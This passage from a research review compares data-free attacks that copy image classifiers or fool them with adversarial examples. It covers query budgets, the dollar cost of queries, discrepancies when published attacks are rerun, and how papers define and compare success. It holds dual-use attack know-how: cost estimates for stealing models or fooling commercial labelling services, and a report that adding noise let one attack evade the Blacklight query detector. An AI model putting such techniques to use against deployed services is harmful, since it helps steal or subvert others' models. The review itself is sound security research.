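DaST's success rates also vary widely. Wang and colleagues tested it against a CIFAR-10 VGG-16 using soft labels and PGD in two papers. They reported 32.45% in *Delving into Data* and 56.25% in *DST*. The earlier paper states a perturbation bound of 8 and the later one states none, so a larger bound could plausibly explain the higher score. A different substitute could too.

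On the Azure tutorial model, the DaST paper reports 98.35% with hard labels and BIM, while Zhang and colleagues measured 74.16%. The obvious documented difference here is the query budget, which was 20 million in the DaST paper and 10,000 in Zhang and colleagues' test.

### Uncounted queries do not fully explain IDEAL

IDEAL's drop from 68.82% to 20.40% has the best-documented cause of any gap in the tables. According to *CaBaGe*, IDEAL's published code sends altered images without counting them as queries. For the CIFAR data sets, the code can produce up to 162 versions of each image. For the others, it only flips images, so the true query count is at most double the reported one.

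If the extra queries were the whole explanation, the other data sets should have lost much less accuracy when *CaBaGe*'s researchers removed the alterations. They did not:

| Data set and victim | Possible versions per image | IDEAL's own paper | Rerun without alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AlexNet | 2 | 96.51% | 66.30% |
| FashionMNIST, AlexNet | 2 | 86.14% | 35.20% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 2 | 87.65% | 72.60% |
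| ImageNet subset, VGG-16 | 2 | 57.95% | 20.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 162 | 68.82% | 20.40% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 162 | 36.96% | 7.94% |

The score on FashionMNIST fell by 51 points, slightly more than on CIFAR-10, even though at most half of the FashionMNIST queries were uncounted, so something else must have lowered the scores as well.

Removing the flips and shifts also makes the training images less varied, which could make the substitute overfit. *CaBaGe* could not obtain the original victims, so it trained new ones and picked those with similar accuracy where possible. It also ran the corrected IDEAL with one fixed random seed but averaged the other attacks over three runs. All of these may have contributed to the difference in scores. In Vo and colleagues' separate test, IDEAL reached 96.96% on MNIST, close to the original figure.

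With 250,000 correctly counted queries, IDEAL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is probably between 20% and 69%, because an attacker could still train on altered images without sending them to the target model.

### How much one setting changed DisGUIDE

Rerunning an attack with its own code makes its published scores easier to reproduce. *CaBaGe*, which shares its lead author with DisGUIDE, reports new DisGUIDE runs with the large query budgets, and their accuracies were in line with the published ones. It also adds DisGUIDE's agreement scores on CIFAR-10, which were 96.82% with soft labels and 89.38% with hard labels.

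When Nguyen and colleagues reran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 with hard labels, its accuracy was 6.1 points lower than in its own paper, possibly because they used a different input scaling and learning rate. That drop is larger than MetaDFME's 3.42-point lead over DisGUIDE in the same test. MetaDFME led by 10.3 points on MNIST, and the two attacks were 0.26 points apart on SVHN.

With small budgets, a single setting can decide the outcome. *CaBaGe* ran DisGUIDE with its original three batches of replayed images per round and again with twelve, without changing anything else:

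| Data set and victim | DisGUIDE, 3 batches | DisGUIDE, 12 batches | CaBaGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AlexNet | 18.11% | 74.10% | 86.08% |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 19.39% | 64.01% | 74.46% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 79.96% | 88.37% | 84.14% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 18.05% | 22.04% | 26.34% |

More replay raised accuracy by 56 points on MNIST, and on the SVHN VGG-16 it moved DisGUIDE from behind CaBaGE to ahead of it. These changes are unlikely to be due to chance, because CaBaGE's scores on these four victims changed by less than 2 points between two separate sets of runs.

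Researchers who rerun an older attack with its default settings could therefore underestimate it badly. But the best setting isn't obvious. In another experiment in the same paper, accuracy on the SVHN VGG-16 fell as replay increased, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in the table.

### Different victims, different winners

Even within one paper, the order of the attacks depends on the victim. The table gives Yang and colleagues' targeted success rates with PGD on CIFAR-10, with each attack's rank in brackets:

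| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOEnsAttack | 95.44% (1) | 97.82% (1) | 51.79% (1) |
| STDatav2 | 95.13% (2) | 91.48% (3) | 44.23% (2) |
| DFMS | 87.67% (3) | 43.21% (5) | 12.40% (6) |
| DisGUIDE | 69.46% (4) | 95.32% (2) | 31.56% (4) |
| DFME (soft labels) | 57.20% (5) | 85.24% (4) | 34.70% (3) |
| IDEAL | 36.81% (6) | 31.81% (6) | 12.78% (5) |
| DFTA | 27.38% (7) | 27.22% (7) | 12.05% (7) |

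DFMS beats DisGUIDE by 18 points on the VGG-19 but loses to it by 52 points on the ResNet-34. If one paper tested only the VGG-19 and another only the ResNet-34, they would rank the two attacks in opposite order. Only KOEnsAttack and DFTA keep the same rank on all three victims.

Yang and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The similarity between one of their two substitutes, a VGG-13, and the VGG-19 victim doesn't seem to explain it, because that should help every attack, and DisGUIDE and DFME did much better on the ResNet-34. DFMS may have had a bad run on the ResNet-34. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how much its scores vary between runs. In Dual Students' paper, DFMS with hard labels fooled a ResNet-34 more often than Dual Students did, although Dual Students is closely related to DisGUIDE.

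Scores also depend on the data set. On SVHN, where every attack had 2 million queries, DisGUIDE's targeted success rate was 75.15%, while the rates for KOEnsAttack, DFMS, DFME and STDatav2 ranged from 86% to 92%.

### One step or several

The method used to craft adversarial examples can change the scores as much as the choice of attack does. The table compares FGSM, PGD and BIM in Yang and colleagues' tests, where the victim models are a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for Tiny ImageNet.

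| Attack | CIFAR-10, targeted: FGSM, PGD, BIM | Tiny ImageNet, untargeted: FGSM, PGD, BIM |
|---|---|---|
| KOEnsAttack | 27.79%, 97.82%, 98.66% | 79.34%, 78.23%, 85.65% |
| DisGUIDE | 21.81%, 95.32%, 97.11% | 62.77%, 39.35%, 49.17% |
| STDatav2 | 21.90%, 91.48%, 94.33% | 42.76%, 17.64%, 26.72% |
| DFME (soft labels) | 17.63%, 85.24%, 89.10% | 49.59%, 57.58%, 61.53% |

On CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE's targeted success rate falls from 95.32% with PGD to 21.81% with FGSM, even though the substitutes are the same. FGSM's single large step often moves an image out of its class (DisGUIDE's untargeted rate with FGSM is 76.94%), but seldom into the target class. The success rates of all the attacks fall similarly, so their order hardly changes. DisGUIDE and STDatav2 swap places, but they are only 0.09 points apart with FGSM.

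On Tiny ImageNet, the choice between FGSM and PGD does change how the attacks rank. DisGUIDE beats DFME by 13 points with FGSM but loses to it by 18 points with PGD. FGSM did better than PGD for five of the seven attacks, although Yang and colleagues say that its examples often transfer poorly. PGD probably did worse because its repeated steps follow details of the substitute that the victim does not share, which does more harm when the substitute is a poor copy.

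### When nearly every attack succeeds

On the easier victims, untargeted success rates are now so close to 100% that they no longer separate the best attacks. The table shows the range of scores among the leading attacks in Yang and colleagues' PGD tests on CIFAR-10:

| Victim | Attacks | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | KOEnsAttack, DisGUIDE, STDatav2, DFME | 97.14% to 99.78% | 85.24% to 97.82% |
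| VGG-19 | KOEnsAttack, STDatav2, DFMS, DisGUIDE, DFME | 95.20% to 99.89% | 57.20% to 95.44% |

On the VGG-19, five attacks are spread over 38 points in the targeted test but less than 5 in the untargeted one. On the ResNet-34, KOEnsAttack leads DisGUIDE by 0.18 points, or at most 18 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The substitutes' random starting weights could easily cause a difference that small.

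The vision transformer is still hard enough to tell the attacks apart, with untargeted rates from 33.16% for IDEAL to 82.60% for KOEnsAttack.

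## What query counts leave out and which attacks can be compared

Two attacks with the same query budget can require very different resources. A published budget usually covers only the run that produced the reported score. It omits the runs researchers made to find good settings, the real images they used to evaluate the substitute model, and the computing time.

### Costs outside the budget

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that DFME's query budgets exclude tuning, which their experiments suggest can take many queries. They tried five values for the number of random directions in each gradient estimate. The five runs took 70 million queries in total to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, three and a half times DFME's standard budget. The attacker also has to choose the step size, the learning rates and how often to update each network.

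An attacker could save these queries by tuning the settings on their own classifier and reusing the best ones on the victim. That should help with rough choices, but settings that work well on one classifier don't always work well on another. IDEAL, for example, worked best with five generator steps on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10, where using only five lowered accuracy by 11 points.

Researchers also use real, labelled images to decide when to stop an attack or which substitute to keep. If the victim supplies the labels, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting those queries in the budget. For a substitute that is about 85% accurate, 1,000 images are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 2 points, and 100 images to within about 7. Even 100 would have been enough to detect the sudden drop to 51% in the DisGUIDE rerun. An extra 1,000 queries add little to a budget of 20 million, but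 equal a fifth of a budget of 5,000.

Using real images to choose the substitute is the bigger problem, because a data-free attacker is supposed to have none. An attacker with 100 real images could save far more queries by using them to guide the generator, as in MAZE-PD. A score that depends on choosing the substitute with real images therefore assumes an odd attacker who has them but uses them only for checking.

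Attackers can often use more computing time instead of more queries. DisGUIDE's additional replay, KOEnsAttack's gradient steps and a second substitute all take extra time to get more from each answer. This is usually cheaper for the attacker. At half a cent per query, the highest price that Rosenthal and colleagues cite, the 5-million-query difference between KOEnsAttack's and DisGUIDE's budgets would cost $25,000. If a graphics card cost $2 an hour, taking five gradient steps instead of one would add at most $14.

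### The budget allowed and the queries needed

Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the query budget from the number of queries, which papers often treat as the same. The budget is an outside limit, such as the attacker's money or a service's cap on each customer. The number of queries is how many the attack needs, for instance to reach the point where the substitute stops improving. Most researchers choose their own budget, so a large one doesn't prove that the attack needed it. DFTA scored almost the same on MNIST with half its budget, whereas DFME was still improving at 30 million queries on CIFAR-10.

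The number of queries needed to reach a given accuracy, on which DisGUIDE bases its claimed savings, also depends on the budget the researchers planned for, so it is a less fair basis for comparison than it looks. Truong and colleagues cut the learning rate of DFME's substitute three times, after 10%, 30% and 50% of the run. In a run of 20 million queries, the last cut comes at 10 million. DFME reached 85% accuracy just after that cut, at 10.04 million queries with one random direction and 10.02 million with three.

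Accuracy often jumps when the learning rate falls, because the updates become less erratic. DFME's figure of about 10 million queries therefore probably depends as much on the schedule as on the attack. In a run planned for 10 million queries, the last learning-rate cut would have come at 5 million, and DFME might have reached 85% accuracy sooner. An attack can look less efficient than it is when its result for a small budget is taken from a run planned for a large one. A fairer test would run each attack separately at every budget.

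### Queries per training image

A raw query count is hard to interpret without knowing how large the victim's task is. Oliynyk and colleagues divide it by the number of images in the victim's training set. The table below applies this scale to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Its last column uses the price of half a cent per query.

| Query budget | Queries per training image | Attacks with this budget | Cost |
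|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 600 | MAZE | $150,000 |
| 20 million | 400 | DFME | $100,000 |
| 8 million | 160 | DFMS-HL and DisGUIDE with hard labels | $40,000 |
| 3 million | 60 | KOEnsAttack | $15,000 |
| 500,000 | 10 | LCA | $2,500 |
| 250,000 | 5 | DFTA and IDEAL, by their own counts | $1,250 |
| 30,000 | 0.6 | QEDG | $150 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | Shi and colleagues' attack | $25 |

Attacks that send real images mostly use no more than one query per training image, because the attacker's image collection limits how many they can send. In the experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, data-free attacks with budgets of millions of queries used at least 100 queries per training image. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs at least 100 queries to make up for what the victim model learned from one training image.

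The ratio is large partly because the victim's owner could reuse images and DFME did not. DFME's victim went through its training set 200 times, so it processed 10 million images, counting repeats. DFME's substitute trained on about 14 million synthetic images, each of them once. By this measure, a synthetic image was not much less useful than a real one. The attacker still pays for every new image, however, so the ratio remains a reasonable measure of cost.

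The number of queries per training image is a poor measure of difficulty. KOEnsAttack had 4 million queries for each dataset, or 80 per training image on CIFAR-100 and 40 on Tiny ImageNet. Its targeted success rate was 60% on CIFAR-100 and 15% on Tiny ImageNet, even though the ratio alone would suggest that the attack was twice as efficient on Tiny ImageNet.

Oliynyk and colleagues also mention dividing the query count by the number of parameters in the victim. A ResNet-34 has roughly 21 million parameters, so DFME used about one query per parameter. This measure has a similar flaw, because an attack would score better on a larger victim even if that victim were no harder to copy.

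Perhaps few real services allow query budgets like those at the top of the table. The review cites a survey of deployed models in which most could not be queried at all. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, and some models allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries. Even when access is unlimited, a monitoring system can block a suspicious customer after as few as 100 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that attacks needing millions of queries are probably useless under such limits. The only attack in the table anywhere near these limits uses 5,000 queries and relies on a pretrained image generator.

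### When a substitute pays off

An attacker who only wants to fool the victim can skip training a substitute and instead query the victim separately for each image. Which method uses fewer queries depends on how many images they want to attack.

Suppose that training the substitute takes *Q* queries and that a share *a* of the adversarial examples crafted on it fool the victim. The other method needs *q* queries for each success. For *N* images, the substitute produces *aN* successes at a cost of *Q*, and the other method would need *aNq* queries for the same number. The substitute is cheaper when

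$$N>\frac{Q}{a\,q},$$

which is close to *Q*/*q* when nearly every example succeeds.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent value for *q*. Its attack, DPAttack, is untargeted and uses hard labels. It starts with a pattern of which pixel values to raise and which to lower, based on the image's mix of coarse and fine detail. It then reverses the direction for groups of pixels and keeps the reversals that let a smaller change fool the victim.

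On 200 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-50 victim and a perturbation bound of 0.05 (about 13/255), DPAttack succeeded on every image and took 180 queries on average. The median was only 39, because a few difficult images required most of the queries. The average is the right figure because the attacker has to query the difficult images too.

For CIFAR-10 and a VGG-16 victim, Liu and colleagues report how often the attack succeeded within different limits:

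| Most queries allowed per image | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 14.5% | 30.0% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

These rates and those at the intermediate limits imply an average of roughly 140 to 225 queries per image, so 180 is a fair estimate for CIFAR-10 as well. The CIFAR-10 figures also do not account for some tuning, since they come from a version with the block size that gave the best success rates overall.

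The next table applies *q* = 180 to untargeted CIFAR-10 results with hard labels. DFTA appears twice because Yang and colleagues' rerun gave a much lower success rate.

| Attack | Victim | Query budget | Success rate | Images needed to pay off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisGUIDE, rerun | VGG-19 | 8 million | 95.50% | 46,500 |
| KOEnsAttack | VGG-19 | 3 million | 99.89% | 16,700 |
| LCA | ResNet-18 | 500,000 | 90.65% | 3,100 |
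| DFTA, own paper | ResNet-34 | 250,000 | 99.41% | 1,400 |
| DFTA, rerun | ResNet-34 | 8 million | 52.90% | 84,000 |

DPAttack could attack all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with about 1.8 million queries, fewer than KOEnsAttack needs before it crafts its first adversarial example. This comparison is rough because the victim models differ and the perturbation bounds may too. A tighter bound would raise *q*, which favors the substitute, but it would also lower the substitute's success rate.

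The number of images needed also grows as per-image attacks come to use fewer queries. Mahmood and Rathbun report that RayS, a hard-label attack from 2020, took 748 queries on average on an ImageNet classifier. With that value of *q*, KOEnsAttack would use fewer queries in total after about 4,000 images instead of 16,700.

An attacker who doesn't care which images fool the classifier can use even fewer queries per success by giving up early on each image. DPAttack succeeds on 14.5% of CIFAR-10 images within ten queries. If the attacker abandons the rest at that point, each success takes at most 69 queries on average, and KOEnsAttack uses fewer queries in total only after about 43,500 successes.

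A substitute saves more queries when attacks are targeted, because attacks that query the victim for every image need many more queries to reach a chosen class. In the ImageNet results that Mahmood and Rathbun collected, the soft-label attack TREMBA needed 27 queries for an untargeted example and 443 for a targeted one. P-RGF, another soft-label attack, needed 328 and 5,498, so the increase was about 16-fold for both. If the same factor applied to DPAttack, *q* would be about 3,000, and KOEnsAttack, whose targeted success rate on the VGG-19 is over 95%, would need fewer queries in total than DPAttack after roughly 1,000 images. The factor is probably smaller on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes to ImageNet's thousand.

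Both methods need more queries per success when the victim resists adversarial examples. Some owners train their classifier on adversarial examples to build this resistance (adversarial training). Against such a victim on CIFAR-10, DPAttack succeeded on only 22.5% of images within 1,000 queries. It used about 3,700 queries per success, including those used on the images where it failed. Training a substitute would then start saving queries after far fewer images if its examples still worked, but adversarial training is meant to stop those examples too.

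The query count leaves out some advantages of a substitute. A substitute can produce an example that works on the first try, which matters if the attacker can submit each image only once. Its training queries may also be harder to detect. A defence called Blacklight looks for the long series of nearly identical images that a per-image attack sends. In Liu and colleagues' test, Blacklight caught most of the earlier per-image attacks every time, but it missed DPAttack when the queries included random noise, so the substitute's advantage may not last. Blacklight might also detect DFME and MAZE, because they estimate gradients from slightly shifted copies of one image.

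Commercial services may be easier to fool than the victim models used in research. Liu and colleagues report success rates between 75% and 100% on four image-labelling services at a bound of 0.05, with about 20 queries per successful image. A substitute trained with 3 million queries would have to produce some 150,000 successful images to match that rate.

This calculation applies only to attackers who want to fool the victim model. DPAttack does not produce a copy of that model, so it is not an alternative for attackers who want to use or sell one.

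### Grouping attacks by what the attacker knows

To decide which copying attacks can be compared at all, Oliynyk and colleagues group them by what the attacker knows. They found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour and reviewed the 47 that attack image classifiers. Few of these papers state their assumptions clearly, so the reviewers worked out most of them from the experiments. Their framework asks three questions:

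- **Data.** Does the attacker have images like the victim's training images, other images on the same subject, unrelated images, or none?
- **Outputs.** Does the victim return hard labels, probabilities, or explanations of its predictions?
- **Architecture.** Is the substitute's network the same as the victim's or different?

The answers give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 groups. The reviewers argue that, in principle, two attacks can be meaningfully compared only if they are in the same group. By that rule, most attacks in the literature can't be compared with each other. The largest group, for attackers with unrelated images, hard labels and a different architecture, contains at most 11 of the 47 papers, and two of those are there only because they don't specify the architecture. A quarter of the groups are empty, and more than half contain three papers or fewer.

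The rule rightly keeps a soft-label result from being counted as an improvement on a hard-label one, but it is too strict in one respect. A comparison is still informative if the attacker with less information scores better under otherwise equal conditions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, KOEnsAttack beat DFME on all three CIFAR-10 victims although only DFME received soft labels. The two attacks belong in different groups, but KOEnsAttack's disadvantage makes the result stronger evidence in its favor.

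In other respects the rule is too loose. It puts DFTA's results from its own paper and from Yang and colleagues' rerun in the same group, although one success rate is almost twice the other. The three questions don't cover the victim's accuracy, the substitute's size or how carefully the researchers tuned the attack.

They also don't cover pretrained models. Oliynyk and colleagues recognise that such models can help an attacker a great deal and urge researchers to report whether they use them, but left them out of the framework because too few papers do so. Only 18 of the 47 papers say whether the substitute started from pretrained weights, and only 7 say whether the victim did. As a result, Hondru and Ionescu's attack, which uses a pretrained diffusion model, is in the same group as DFTA, which trains its generator from scratch. Adding two yes-or-no questions, on whether the substitute and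 the generator were pretrained, would fix this but would increase the number of groups from 24 to 96, or about two for every paper in the review.

### Two meanings of "data-free"

The framework also depends on what counts as having no data. Oliynyk and colleagues found two definitions in use. Under the strict one, a data-free attack uses no real images at any stage. Under the loose one, it only has to train the substitute without them, so the attacker may still use real images to train the generator. Several of the attacks in question meet one definition but not the other:

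| Attack | No real images at any stage | Final substitute trained without real images |
|---|---|---|
| DFME, MAZE, DFTA, DisGUIDE, KOEnsAttack | yes | yes |
| DFMS-HL with drawn shapes | yes | yes |
| DFMS-HL with photographs | no | yes |
| STDatav1 | no | yes |
| STDatav2 | no | no |
| LCA, DiMEx, Shi and colleagues' attack | no, because of Stable Diffusion's training | yes |

The reviewers chose the loose definition of "data-free". They concede that an attack that trains its generator on unrelated photographs needs the same data as one that sends those photographs to the victim. They still group the first attack with the data-free attacks because many attacks that don't use such photographs rely on a public generator, which was itself trained on real images.

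This reasoning fits badly with the rest of the framework. The groups are supposed to reflect what the attacker has, but the loose definition depends on how the attacker uses it. Read literally, this definition could even include MAZE-PD, which uses 100 real images from the victim's training set, as long as those images only train the generator. The reviewers themselves say there are reasonable arguments for other choices.

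The strict definition is clearer, and it separates DFME from attacks that start with photographs or a pretrained generator. One drawback is that it puts 4,000 bird photographs in the same category as Stable Diffusion's far larger training set. A paper could avoid the dispute over definitions, and give readers more information than the label "data-free" does, by stating which real images the attacker has, which pretrained models the attacker uses, and what data each model was trained on.

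### Success rates still have no common standard

Oliynyk and colleagues accept accuracy and agreement as fair measures for comparing attacks if everyone uses the same test images, but they don't accept comparing attack success rates across papers. Twelve of the papers they reviewed report such rates, five using only FGSM, four using only PGD and three using both. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the perturbation bounds range from 0.01 to 0.9, with Dual Students' 3/255 at the bottom. With a bound of 0.5, an attacker could turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no person could classify. Oliynyk and colleagues note that a difference in the bound may affect the success rate more than the choice of copying attack does.

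They therefore leave out papers that report only how well adversarial examples transfer, and they name DaST and the attack by Sun and colleagues as examples. This is sensible for a review of copying, but it excludes much of the research on fooling the victim. The same rule would exclude DST, LCA and KOEnsAttack. DaST's exclusion is hard to justify, because Zhou and colleagues did report their substitutes' accuracy.

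The review recommends that every paper report both accuracy and agreement, state its assumptions, compare its attack with others in the same group, test each component separately and publish its code. It also recommends using the same victim as earlier work or one of similar accuracy. These steps would have prevented several discrepancies between papers. Publishing the victim's weights would help most, since it would remove one difference with almost no effort.

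The recommendations are less helpful for comparing attack success. Accuracy and agreement cannot replace a success rate, and the reviewers advise researchers to borrow from existing adversarial-example benchmarks. But the strong attacks in those benchmarks mostly search for weaknesses in a classifier whose gradients the attacker knows. A method that is excellent at fooling the substitute may still transfer worse than a simpler one, as PGD often did in Yang and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet tests.

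To compare success rates, Mahmood and Rathbun check whether each paper counts an adversarial example as successful only if the victim misclassifies it, the attacker stayed within a query limit, and the change to the image stayed within a bound. Two rates are comparable only if the papers apply the same conditions with the same limits. In their survey, ZO-ADMM's 100% success rate is not comparable with the Square attack's 92.2%, because ZO-ADMM had no perturbation bound. Only two of the 20 attacks they surveyed were evaluated under all three conditions.

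This test works less well for substitutes. Its query limit applies to each image, but training a substitute uses the whole query budget before the attacker picks an image. The test would therefore not distinguish a data-free attack that used 20 million queries from one that used 5,000. The perturbation condition is also hard to apply to DaST, because its paper gives only an average distance.

A usable standard for these attacks would have to fix the victim, the starting images, the crafting method and the perturbation bound, and state whether examples that fail on the substitute count as failures. It would be better to report success rates at several bounds than at one, because attacks whose rates differ on a difficult victim can all reach nearly 100% at the same bound on an easy one. The standard should also include targeted success rates for the same reason.

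Even then, researchers would have to decide how much to tune the older attacks. The review recommends suitable baselines but sets no rule for tuning them, so researchers can still tune their own attack and leave the others at their default settings. They could address this by giving every attack the same number of tuning runs and reporting how many queries those runs used.
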